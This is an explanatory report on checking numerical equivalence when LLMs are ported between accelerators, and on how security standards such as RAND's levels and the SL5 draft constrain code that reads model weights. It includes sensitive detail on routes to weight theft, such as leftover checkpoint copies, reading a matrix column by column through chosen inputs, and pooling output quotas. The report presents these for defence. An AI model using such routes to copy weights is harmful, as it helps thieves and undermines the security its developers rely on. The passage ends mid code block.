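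In FP16, large values can overflow, and small gradients can round to zero unless the software scales them up. Qi and colleagues also got good results with a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but they acknowledge that overflow could be a problem in much larger models. Training in BF16 and running the engine in FP32 was stable, but inference took nearly three times as long.

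Matching the kernels removes the mismatch completely, whatever the number format, but engineers have to align two large programs. Qi and colleagues doubt that this work will carry over easily to other models and frameworks, and they call low precision the root cause of the mismatch. The Thinking Machines result suggests that the mismatch can also be seen as a difference in rounding, since the two programs would give identical numbers if they rounded in the same way. Researchers are still studying the question, for example in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

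Some developers accept a larger mismatch for speed. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems that run the engine at 8-bit precision or lower and correct for the difference. Mixture-of-experts models need extra care because a rounding error can send a token to a different expert. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to record the engine's choice of experts and make the trainer use the same ones. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports combining this with a cap on the importance ratio.

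Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow in the runs that later collapsed. Software could watch for this growth and raise an alarm without showing anyone the weights.

### Why a tolerance is necessary

A test can require identical bits if the chip, software and batch size are the same. Between different chips, there is usually no single correct bit pattern. When Cooper and colleagues ran LayerCast's linear layers on different GPUs, the results often differed in 88% to 99% of their numbers, but by at most five millionths of the output's scale. LayerCast and the new kernels were about equally close to a much more precise 64-bit calculation, so neither was clearly more accurate.

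Someone therefore has to choose a tolerance tight enough to catch real faults but loose enough to allow harmless rounding. Thinking Machines Lab warns engineers against simply raising the limit when a test fails. One way to set the limit is the R-ratio, which compares a port's error with the error that lower precision alone would cause. The choice of inputs matters as much as the tolerance. When the accelerator in Apple's M1 slices a tensor in a certain way, it multiplies the values by 16 internally, so anything above 4,094 becomes infinity. The M5 doesn't have this fault, but a test with small inputs would show the two chips in close agreement.

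## How is a port to a new accelerator tested layer by layer?

A port is a version of a model's code rewritten for a different chip. AWS's procedure for porting models from Hugging Face's library to Trainium tests each component separately before testing the whole model. An AI agent works through eight stages in a fixed order and may not skip any.

| Stage | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Match each component of the port to its original | – |
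| 1 | Compare short generated texts | more than 30% of tokens match |
| 2 | Test each component alone | R-ratio below 1.2 |
| 3 | Find where the error starts | – |
| 4 | Patch faulty components and retest | R-ratio below 1.2 |
| 5 | Compare the whole model's scores | R-ratio below 1.2 at 95% of positions |
| 6 | Compare the scores' direction and the probabilities | cosine of at least 0.95 at 95% of positions, and a calibrated limit on the change in probabilities |
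| 7 | Run benchmarks | loss of at most 2 points on each |

### The R-ratio

To calculate the R-ratio, the agent gives the same input to three versions of a component: the reference in FP32, the reference in BF16 and the port in BF16. All three start from the same FP32 weights, which the two BF16 versions round. The formula is

*R* = ‖port − reference<sub>FP32</sub>‖ / (‖reference<sub>BF16</sub> − reference<sub>FP32</sub>‖ + ε)

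where ‖ ‖ means squaring every number in a tensor, adding the squares and taking the square root. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose the reference's BF16 output differs from its FP32 output by 0.040. If the port's output differs from the FP32 output by 0.044, *R* is 1.1 and the component passes. If it differs by 0.31, *R* is 7.75 and there is probably a bug. AWS associates ratios from 1.2 to 10 with faults such as a missing multiplier or rounding at the wrong point. A ratio far above 10 suggests a wrong formula or a missing algorithm, such as YaRN, which adjusts rotary embeddings for long texts.

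The port doesn't have to round the same way as the BF16 reference, because *R* is still about 1 if their errors are the same size but in unrelated directions. A ratio below 1 means the port is more precise than the reference, usually because of an unnecessary conversion to FP32, which makes the port slower but not wrong. The ratio doesn't work for the embedding table, which only looks numbers up and so has a baseline error of 0. AWS compares the direction of the outputs there instead.

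### From the component map to a patch

In Stage 0, a script prints the structure of both versions, and someone has to write the map between them by hand. Some differences are normal, such as three attention matrices that become one, but a missing normalisation layer or 47 layers instead of 48 is not. A second script looks for components that use different code on a CPU and on Trainium. The component tests run on a CPU, so each component it finds needs another test for its Trainium code.

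Stage 1 checks that the port can produce coherent text. It runs ten prompts, and the example command generates 32 tokens. The limit is as low as 30% because when two tokens are nearly tied, choosing the other one can change all the text that follows.

Stage 2 starts with simple components such as normalisation and works up to a complete layer, using random inputs and made-up weights. If every ratio is below 1.2, the agent goes straight to Stage 5. Otherwise, Stage 3 looks for two patterns in the ratios. A spike is a high ratio at one component that returns to normal at the next, as in 1.0, 7.8, 1.1, 1.0. AWS attributes this to a misaligned comparison or a transient error. In a step, the ratio stays high at later components, as in 1.0, 7.8, 6.9, 6.5, which suggests a bug whose error carries through to them. The component where the earliest step begins is the most likely source of the bug.

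These patterns are clearest when each component takes the previous one's output. The Stage 2 tests have their own inputs, so a fault can raise the ratio only in later tests that include the faulty component, such as the test of a whole layer.

A spike can also be a real bug. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for silent bugs in distributed training. One bug made the model use the wrong rows of its embedding table when several GPUs shared the table. The error was large in the first few layers and gradually shrank in the later ones, which were correct, so an engineer might have dismissed it as a harmless spike. TTrace can give each component the same input in both versions being compared, so that an error in one component doesn't affect the next.

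In Stage 4, the agent compares the two versions of a failing component and writes a patch. Typical causes of failure are a setting that the original uses but the port ignores, or a scale that the port applies after rounding instead of before. The agent puts the patch in a separate file and leaves the original port unchanged. A patch can fix one component but break a larger unit that contains it, so the agent may have to rerun the full set of tests. The agent must use AWS's main scripts as they are. It and the user may add only the component map, the component tests and the patches.

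### Testing the whole model

Stage 5 runs the compiled model on Trainium with the real weights. The FP32 reference generates a text, and all three versions receive the same tokens from it at each position, a method called teacher forcing. If the reference continues with "Queens" where the port would have generated "New York City", the port still gets "Queens" before it scores the next token.

Stage 6 runs in the same script and adds two measures. The cosine compares the direction of two lists of scores, and is 1 if they are the same apart from their overall size. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities:

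*D* = Σ *P* · ln(*P* / *Q*)

where *P* is the reference's probability for a token, *Q* is the port's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. AWS sets no universal limit for this measure and calibrates it on ports already known to be good. The port must also agree with the reference on the most likely token at more than half of the positions.

Sometimes the whole model fails even though every component passes. The likely cause is then the compiler, which may have fused operations or chosen kernels that round differently, and AWS tells engineers to refer the problem to the compiler team. Another possible cause is a component missing from the map.

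The last stage runs standard benchmarks on both versions. If only mathematics and reasoning scores fall, AWS suspects a precision-sensitive calculation. If every score falls, it suspects a fundamental fault and sends the agent back to Stage 2.

AWS says Stages 0 to 4 don't need Trainium hardware, so most of this testing takes fairly few resources. The whole-model comparison needs much more, because a trillion-parameter reference takes up 4 TB in FP32, before counting the two BF16 versions. AWS recommends disk space of two to five times the model's size for the weights, compiled files and results. For a secret model, much of that data would need the same protection as the original checkpoint.

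### Choosing the tolerance

Many tests use a fixed tolerance instead of a ratio. *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) follows earlier work in accepting a number *b* in place of a correct number *a* if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 · |*b*|

This tolerance is loose enough to let some programs pass after they switch to FP16. How strict it is also depends on the size of the outputs. If every correct output is 0.005, a broken kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

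TTrace derives its limits from the model by running the reference twice, the second time with the inputs randomly changed by about as much as a rounding error. The change in each tensor shows how far rounding alone might move it. (AWS does something similar when the reference can't run in FP32.) Jiang and colleagues show that under certain assumptions, the expected error grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In their measurements, bugs produced errors about 100 times as large as rounding did, so the exact limit didn't matter much.

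TTrace detected 14 silent bugs in NVIDIA's training software, three of them new. It found the embedding bug in 54 seconds by running one training step. Watching the loss would have taken 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes, before the curves differed by 3%. But TTrace needs a reference that runs on one device, so the researchers used models small enough to fit on one.

Amazon's Plumbline system also bases its limits on measured noise. It compares the gradients from one training step with those of an FP32 reference on a CPU. The limit is four times the normal noise, which is either the difference between two identical runs or the difference between the reference's BF16 and FP32 results, whichever is larger. When the precision difference is larger, this is the same calculation as the R-ratio but with a limit of 4 instead of 1.2. Wen and colleagues found ratios of up to 3.44 in runs with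 no known defect, so a limit of 1.2 would have rejected some of them. The noise is probably higher because gradients pass through several layers and back. Engineers can't reuse a limit from one kind of test in another.

The steps that failed because of known defects had ratios of at least 4.35, not far above 3.44. The 4.35 minimum leaves out any defect that stayed below the limit, so it can't show how many defects the test missed.

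*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a study of error detection in matrix multiplication, distinguishes two ways to set an error limit. The first is based on how much error the model can tolerate. One earlier method let accuracy fall by 0.5%. The second is based on how often correct hardware exceeds the limit. With floating-point numbers, a limit based only on the model's tolerance may cause constant false alarms. *TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each operation, using either a mathematical bound or measurements, so that results from different accelerators can be checked against each other.

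Some teams rely mostly on benchmarks. *AdNanny* (2026), which describes a language model for advertising, reports that its developers moved DeepSeek's models to a different training framework. They matched the precision settings for each type of operation, then compared benchmark scores, which differed by 0.64 points on HumanEval and 0.24 on MMLU. They also compared training results on an internal task. These checks may be enough for internal use, but they could easily miss a rare fault.

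### Matching every bit

Facebook, now Meta, took a stricter approach when it moved its recommendation models to another company's accelerators. Deng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Precision Hardware Architectures Meet Recommendation Model Inference at Scale*, explain that a low-precision model couldn't go into service if its prediction error rose by more than 0.05%. Facebook couldn't fully inspect the vendor's kernels, which could change with each software release.

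The engineers therefore wrote CPU versions of the chip's operations that copied its arithmetic exactly, including the order of addition. They required the chip's and CPU's outputs to match bit for bit for single operations, common groups of fused operations and the whole model. They didn't have to judge whether a small difference mattered or how it might grow in later layers. Any mismatch meant that either the chip or the CPU version was doing something they didn't expect.

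Facebook tested separately whether the chip's arithmetic was accurate enough, because identical bits don't show that. The CPU version could stand in for the chip, so the engineers ran it alongside the original model on large amounts of production traffic. If accuracy fell too far, they found the operation responsible and sent the vendor a test case.

The main drawback is the work needed to copy another company's rounding, operation by operation, and keep the copy up to date. The engineers had to repeat the tests after every release, because a change that made a kernel faster could also change its results. They published their reference code and tests so that the vendor could run them too. Deng and colleagues call the work challenging but worthwhile.

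Engineers still use bit-exact tests, mostly for narrower comparisons. Amazon uses them for saved training states and exported weights. Wen and colleagues also mention two recent tools, OpGuard and ForgeTrain. OpGuard looks for the first operation whose output is not bit-identical between two comparable runs. In ForgeTrain, an AI agent builds a training engine that must exactly reproduce selected tensors from a trusted framework before the agent may optimise it. Cooper and colleagues still regard bit-exact matching as an open problem for language models on different vendors' chips.

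Changing the number format can make exact matching easier. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) compared two kernels that multiply 8-bit integers. Integer sums are exact in any order, provided they don't overflow, so the kernels' outputs could differ only when the sums were multiplied by scaling factors and rounded. Chen then reconverted the weights so that every scaling factor was a power of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so the order of the multiplications no longer affects the result.

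The two kernels agreed on only eight of 196 layers in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the original factors, and on all 196 with the new ones. The generated texts also matched for all eight test prompts, in this model and in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. Chen used only one type of GPU. The method might help with other vendors' chips, but it covers only the linear layers, so attention and normalisation could still differ.

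### Errors that pass every limit

Chen also tested the tests by adding deliberate faults to the 8-bit calculation, five of which affected the final scaling and rounding. The tolerance was one BF16 spacing, the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Four of the five faults passed every check in all 4,704 trials. One of these rounded the result an extra time between two multiplications, which changes a number by one spacing at most. The fifth fault, which cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, also stayed within the tolerance, and only an exact comparison with power-of-two scaling factors could catch it. A smaller tolerance would not have helped, because it would allow no difference at all, and correct kernels can differ by one spacing.

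The R-ratio can do better because it combines the errors from a whole tensor. Suppose a linear layer rounds its inputs, weights and outputs, and the three roundings contribute equally to the error. Truncating the output instead of rounding it doubles its typical error, so *R* is √((1 + 1 + 4) / 3), about 1.41, and the layer fails. But an extra rounding of the output only adds a fourth error of the same size, so *R* is √(4/3), about 1.15, and the layer passes.

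A bug generally passes if its error is unrelated to the rounding error and less than about two-thirds as large. With the baseline of 0.040 from the earlier example, a bug could add an error of 0.026 and still pass. If the tensor covers 1,000 tokens and all of that error falls on one of them, the output for that token would be wrong by about 21 times its usual rounding error. *Calibrating the Checksum* summarises research which found that large isolated errors do more harm when a normalisation layer follows, because they distort the averages that the layer uses.

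The whole-model limits also have gaps. Since they apply to 95% of positions, a port could pass while being badly wrong at one position in 20. A cosine of 0.95 allows an error about a third as large as the scores. Cosine also ignores the scores' overall size. If a port multiplied every score by 1.5, the cosine would still be 1, but a token with a 73% chance against one rival would now have 82%. The R-ratio or the Kullback–Leibler divergence should detect that. The requirement to agree on the most likely token half the time is very loose, since correct models on different GPUs usually disagree at fewer than one position in 100.

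Benchmarks are a noisy check. The example configuration in AWS's guide uses 200 questions per task, so a loss of 2 points is four questions. If rounding changed the result on ten questions, with an equal chance of helping or hurting on each, a correct port would show a net loss of more than four questions about 5% of the time. A port with a real loss of one point would usually pass.

An error that passes all of these limits would most likely be serious but rare, and would depend on something the tests keep constant. AWS's example generates only 32 tokens, so it is a poor test of long conversations. Nine of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found in training software depended on the length of the text. In one case, a run exhausted its memory on data that included a text of 67,877 tokens. A kernel can also work at one batch size and fail at another.

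The reference may also share the port's mistake. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. Sometimes there is no suitable reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face version when they tested it, so their system reported neither a pass nor a fail for its layers. Where a tolerance might hide a particular fault, the system adds that fault to a copy of the data and passes the test only if the fault is detected. This rule seems sensible for AWS's limits too.

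### The Claude faults of 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and holds them to what it calls "strict equivalence standards". *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describe three faults that still made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

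| Fault | Started | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens | 5 August | Sonnet 4 |
| Misconfigured TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to unsuitable tokens | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug on TPUs sometimes removed the most likely token | 25 August | Haiku 3.5, and probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

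The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share peaked at 0.18%. The second fault produced Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers and syntax errors in code.

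The compiler bug most closely resembles the errors that a parity test should find. To choose the next token, the software first picks the most likely candidates. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 for speed. Different operations could then rank different tokens highest, and the most likely token was sometimes missing from the candidates.

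Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed another fault. A fast approximate method of finding the top candidates gave completely wrong results for some combinations of batch size and model configuration. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and used FP32 for more of the calculation, accepting a small loss of speed.

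The component tests in AWS's procedure could have missed this, because the fault was in the code that chooses a token after the model has scored them all. A simple check could give that code made-up scores at many batch sizes and confirm that the top token is always on the list. The check wouldn't need a tolerance, but it would have to run inside the full compiled program, because the bug depended on the surrounding operations.

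Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't show the decline that users reported. The company explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programmer quoted by InfoQ criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Anthropic said it would make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added tests for unexpected characters.

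Access controls also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they couldn't examine many of the bad answers. In response, Anthropic planned better debugging tools that would still protect users' privacy. The published accounts don't mention any delay caused by restricted access to the weights, but engineers would face a similar problem if a fault appeared only with weights they couldn't inspect.

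### Formal proof

A mathematical proof that two programs are equivalent would cover every input, including untested ones. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, describe Emerge, a system that compares a model's version in Hugging Face's library with its version in vLLM. Emerge treats each version as a graph of operations and tries to match the two graphs, starting from the inputs. If two operations are the same and have equal inputs, their outputs must be equal. When the operations differ, Emerge runs both versions, looks for matching values and proposes a rule that might explain the match.

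Under one rule, cutting a tensor into pieces of 512 columns is the same as cutting it into three equal parts. This is true only if the tensor has 1,536 columns, and a solver can prove the rule under that condition. Emerge can then reuse the rule in other layers. But vLLM computes attention in a single fused kernel, and the graph doesn't show what happens inside it. Emerge can only test that kernel on random inputs, so the overall result isn't a complete proof. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems that the software's developers confirmed.

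Jiang and colleagues considered but rejected formal proof for TTrace. They judged it infeasible to trace complex distributed programs, especially those with custom GPU kernels. Even with a full trace, formulas that contain exponentials and other non-linear operations can take a great deal of computation to check. To simplify the problem, provers usually treat the numbers as exact. Under that assumption, (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256 + (1 + 1), although the two give different answers in BF16. Such a proof can show that a port uses the right formula, but not that its rounding errors are small enough.

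A proof about the graph also doesn't cover the compiler or the chip. It wouldn't have ruled out Anthropic's compiler bug, which came from how the compiler translated correct instructions. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) points out two practical problems with an earlier approach. That approach needs a detailed record of how tensors in the two versions correspond, which many frameworks don't keep, and a failed proof may not show which line of code is wrong.

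Proof is more practical for parallelism layouts, where the program divides tensors and combines the results in fairly regular ways. Wen and colleagues describe TrainVerify, which proves that a plan for dividing a computation among devices is equivalent to the single-device plan. A team could use such a proof to check how a port divides the model, but would still have to run the kernels on the new chip and measure their errors.

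## What do weight-security standards demand of code that reads every parameter?

A converter can produce the correct file and also send a copy of the weights to a thief. Correctness tests won't reveal this, so security standards limit who can change the program, what else can run beside it and how much data can leave the machine. RAND's 2024 study and the SL5 Task Force's draft standard both include such limits.

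### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and proposed a security level for each group. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect programs reading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access controls and a log of who opened the weights |
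| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, kept on servers and never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A few centrally managed copies, and access only through a restricted interface |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, a strict list of permitted programs, and confidential computing |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation, or sealed devices that can't output the weights |

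RAND offers these levels as planning benchmarks for security teams and doesn't certify anyone against them. In 2024, it judged that no company could yet reach level 5.

The engineers who reshard and convert checkpoints are insiders, and RAND's security levels don't aim to protect against insiders until level 3. Below that level, a company can let a trusted engineer run a script on the weights.

### Extra copies

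RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding a copy that is less well protected than the main one, such as a backup, a leftover training checkpoint, or a copy that a researcher meant to delete. Sometimes nobody remembers that the copy exists. RAND's examples involve data other than weights. Thieves stole a laptop onto which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had copied the records of 17.5 million people, and hackers found Uber's user data in backups on a less secure system.

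A company training a large model has many chances to leave a copy of the weights undeleted. A training run that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes for 54 days writes about 2,600 of them. If the clean-up software misses 1%, about 26 remain, and one from the last few days would probably be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. Resharding scripts such as ByteDance's old ones and converters such as LoongForge's add more copies.

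At level 2, RAND urges companies to consolidate their copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. It still lets researchers make untracked copies, as long as each has the same protections. At level 3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any deliberate copy of the full weights, and RAND would let only 20 people make one.

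RAND's examples of deliberate copying are setting up a new data centre and duplicating a production model. A converted checkpoint is also a full copy of the weights, so on a strict reading every conversion would need an executive's approval. No executive could approve each of ByteDance's 190 resharding requests a day. Load-time resharding avoids much of the problem because it doesn't write another checkpoint.

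### Permitted interfaces

At level 3, even authorised people may not read the weights directly. They have to use an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND describes three kinds.

One option is to give researchers a set of functions that the security team has reviewed, so they can work with the model without ever receiving its weights. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one function that takes a list of numbers for each token and returns the final layer's outputs, and another that takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs.

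The reviewers have to consider what a function could reveal if someone calls it many times. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position. Someone could extract the whole model by calling it enough times, even though a single call reveals almost nothing.

A parity test could leak weights in a similar way if it let an engineer choose the input to a matrix multiplication and see the output. If the input is a 1 followed by zeros, the output is the matrix's first column. By moving the 1 to each position in turn, the engineer could copy an 8,000-column matrix with 8,000 inputs. A test that chooses its own inputs and returns only an R-ratio would be much safer. Resharding is simpler still, since the engineer only needs to supply a layout and receive a pass or fail.

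Another option is to let people run any code but limit how much data they can take out. This would suit an engineer who is looking for a fault and doesn't know which test will find it. RAND suggests a total limit of, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year, and an allowance of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts.

These figures are inconsistent for a one-trillion-parameter model. The BF16 weights take up 2 TB, but RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would copy only four bits per weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision. The 4-bit weights take up 500 GB, and a single researcher with a 1 GB monthly quota would reach 1% of that, or 5 GB, in five months. Fifty researchers could take out the whole 4-bit model in ten months. An attacker is unlikely to control all 50 accounts, but RAND also recommends a wide safety margin. Part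 of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous on its own, and thieves may find better ways to compress the weights.

The remaining option is an isolated computer in a guarded room. Engineers can run any code and look at any output, but the computer has no network connection or working ports, and nobody can carry electronic storage in or out. RAND would allow 50 people to work this way, compared with 100 for the output-limited option. This option gives engineers the most freedom to debug, but it costs more and is hard to expand.

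RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows don't fit any of these options, including popular debugging software that gives users full access to the weights.

Whatever the interface, RAND wants the code that accesses the weights to be simple and to use as little outside code as possible. Hugging Face's small safetensors library comes close to this, but ByteCheckpoint is far longer and depends on PyTorch. At least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they run. The company must also keep a read-only reference copy of its security software and regularly compare the installed versions with it. A company that did all this for a converter would already have much of what a fixed pipeline needs.

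### Limits on output

At level 4, RAND requires hardware, such as a low-bandwidth cable, to limit everything leaving the protected site, because it no longer trusts software to do so. It suggests capping total output at 5% of the weights' size per year, though it says the right figure needs more research.

For the same model, counted at four bits per weight, the limit would be 25 GB a year, or about 800 bytes per second. At that rate:

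| Data leaving the site | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of 399 tensors | 13 KB | 16 seconds |
| R-ratios for 320 positions in a parity test | 1.3 KB | 2 seconds |
| Full scores at those positions, with a vocabulary of 100,000 | 128 MB | nearly 2 days |
| The BF16 checkpoint | 2 TB | 80 years |

The checks on a conversion would therefore fit easily within the limit, but the converted checkpoint would not. A parity test would also fit if the program compared the scores inside the site and sent out only the ratios.

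Serving users would be much harder. At about four bytes per token of English text, 800 bytes per second is roughly 200 tokens per second for the whole site. The server that Gond and colleagues tested produced more than four times as many from just 11 requests. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it.

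The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can't protect the weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that restricted interfaces can ease this conflict by letting people do more of their work without full access. Resharding and conversion support this argument, because the people who request them usually want the result and don't need to see the weights.

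### Programs at levels 4 and 5

Level 4 also requires a strict list of permitted programs. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the review because they depend on so much other software. A company would have to do a lot of work to secure them or build its own replacement. This would affect most resharding and conversion tools, because they rely on PyTorch. Changes to the interface code would also have to wait, for example 24 hours, to give several people time to notice anything malicious.

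RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area of a chip. In RAND's design, only audited, signed code runs in this area, and it decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's answers. A converter can't meet that output restriction because it has to output the weights. It would need a different rule, perhaps one that lets it write only encrypted files that another protected area could open.

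At level 5, one of the two ways RAND offers to store the weights is on a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, and the total can't exceed 50 GB a month. That still allows 600 GB to leave in a year, which is more than the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits, so protecting a model of that size depends heavily on the people checking each transfer.

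The other is a sealed device like the hardware security modules that protect important encryption keys. It would support fine-tuning and inference but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI models. If one existed, engineers would probably have to finish any format conversion before loading the weights. RAND leaves open whether the devices could copy weights to one another, which they would need to do to spread a model over more of them.

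### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of its draft standard with advice from security staff at companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, though the advisers don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant to defend against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and up to $1 billion to spend on an operation.

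The draft describes a network with no outside connections. It contains the weight enclaves, where only signed code runs. The accelerators check the signatures themselves, including those on kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations. This could be awkward for software such as Triton, which compiles GPU kernels while it runs, because engineers would have to compile the kernels beforehand and get them signed.

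Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding inside an enclave. An engineer couldn't open a session there, print part of a tensor and try a different conversion rule, and the AI agent in AWS's porting procedure couldn't write a patch there and test it immediately. Both could develop code outside the enclave with made-up weights, then submit the finished code for testing and signing. AWS's component tests already use made-up weights, so the ban would mainly affect the later stages, which run the whole model with real weights.

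The draft requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must hold the highest of its five internal clearances. Each company decides which operations are sensitive. If a company counted every resharding job, a workload like ByteDance's would need 380 approvals a day. It would be more practical for two people to approve the program and its settings, then let it run as often as necessary.

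Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure for the hardware cap on data leaving an enclave, because the right cap depends on the model's size and the expected attackers. They assume the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and say a company needs other controls if this isn't true. They suggest saving bandwidth by combining results inside the enclave or removing a model's reasoning before sending its answer. The draft is meant mainly for companies that use their best models internally to do AI research, so it doesn't have to allow for millions of customers.

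Each enclave must be in one building, and enclaves can't have direct network links to each other. Any transfer that exceeds the cap must go on encrypted physical media, which affects moving weights between sites. Resharding within an enclave doesn't cross its boundary, so the cap wouldn't slow it down.

The rules on hardware could cause more trouble for parity testing. Accelerators in an enclave must be able to prove their identity, keep the host computer out of their memory and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial chips don't fully meet these requirements. Early samples of a new chip may be even further from meeting them, but engineers want to start testing as soon as samples arrive. They could run the component tests outside the enclave, but they couldn't load the real weights until the chip had the necessary protections. The chip company's engineers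 would need a constant escort inside the secure area unless they held the highest clearance.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists uses for enclaves, such as training and inference, and adds unspecified "other operations requiring direct weight access". Resharding, conversion and the final stages of a parity test all seem to qualify, so their programs would run inside an enclave. Under the draft, companies should also prevent attackers from combining approved operations to leak data, which would apply to these programs too.

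### Where the companies stand

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the two companies, said neither was fully at level 3.

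Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to an exact rating, since outsiders can't easily tell how a company restricts its own engineers. But Faisal points out that Anthropic had acknowledged a similar weakness in an August risk report. The company said its safeguards weren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

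*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models, also describes the leading developers' security as roughly level 3. It discusses a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised people reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Gaining use of a model is much less serious than obtaining its weights, but the incident shows how access given to an outside company can spread.

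A company just below level 3 may lack only a few of the measures, so the rating doesn't show how its engineers reshard or convert checkpoints. Redwood Research guesses that most fine-tuning runs from researchers' own scripts. If so, the machines involved would need strict output limits or complete isolation to meet level 3, or the researchers would have to replace their scripts with functions that the security team had reviewed.

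## What would a fixed, audited conversion pipeline look like, and how could it fail?

Nobody seems to have published a complete design for a fixed conversion pipeline, so the table combines parts that companies and researchers have built or proposed for other purposes.

| Part | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Names a checkpoint, a target and a few settings, with no code | RAND's reviewed functions |
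| Mapping | Lists, as data, where each block of each tensor goes | The layout patterns of Lian and colleagues and NVIDIA's conversion rules |
| Converter | Signed code that runs in the weight enclave | The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues |
| Output | Encrypted files that go only to approved storage | RAND |
| Manifest | Signed list of tensors with their shapes, types and hashes | OpenSSF, whose format lists files |
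| Clean-up | Deletes temporary copies, even after a failed job | Hugging Face |
| Report | Gives the user a result and a few numbers | RAND's limits on output |

### Requests and mappings

Users would choose from lists approved by the security team. For example, a user might choose the checkpoint from step 180,000 of a training run, the Hugging Face format in BF16, and one of three storage locations. The program would reject any input not on the lists, including a typed file path.

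Hugging Face runs a public service that is nearly this simple. A user enters the name of a model saved in PyTorch's older format, and a fixed script converts it to safetensors and proposes the new file to the model's owner.

Engineers still have to describe each new model to the converter. In Universal Checkpointing, they do this with its short list of layout patterns, and five fixed operations do the rest. Lian and colleagues point out that the intermediate format also reduces the number of converters. Ten layouts would need 90 programs to convert each one directly into every other, but only 20 to convert each one to and from the common format. (Their intermediate files can be PyTorch `.pt` files, which use pickle, so a secure version should use safetensors instead.)

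A mapping for format conversion can be just as short. This one splits the combined attention matrix from the earlier example, which has eight blocks of 128 rows in the order q0 q1 k0 v0 q2 q3 k1 v1:

```
{"from": "layers.0.qkv", "rows_per_block": 128,
 "to": {"layers.0.q": [0,1,4,5],
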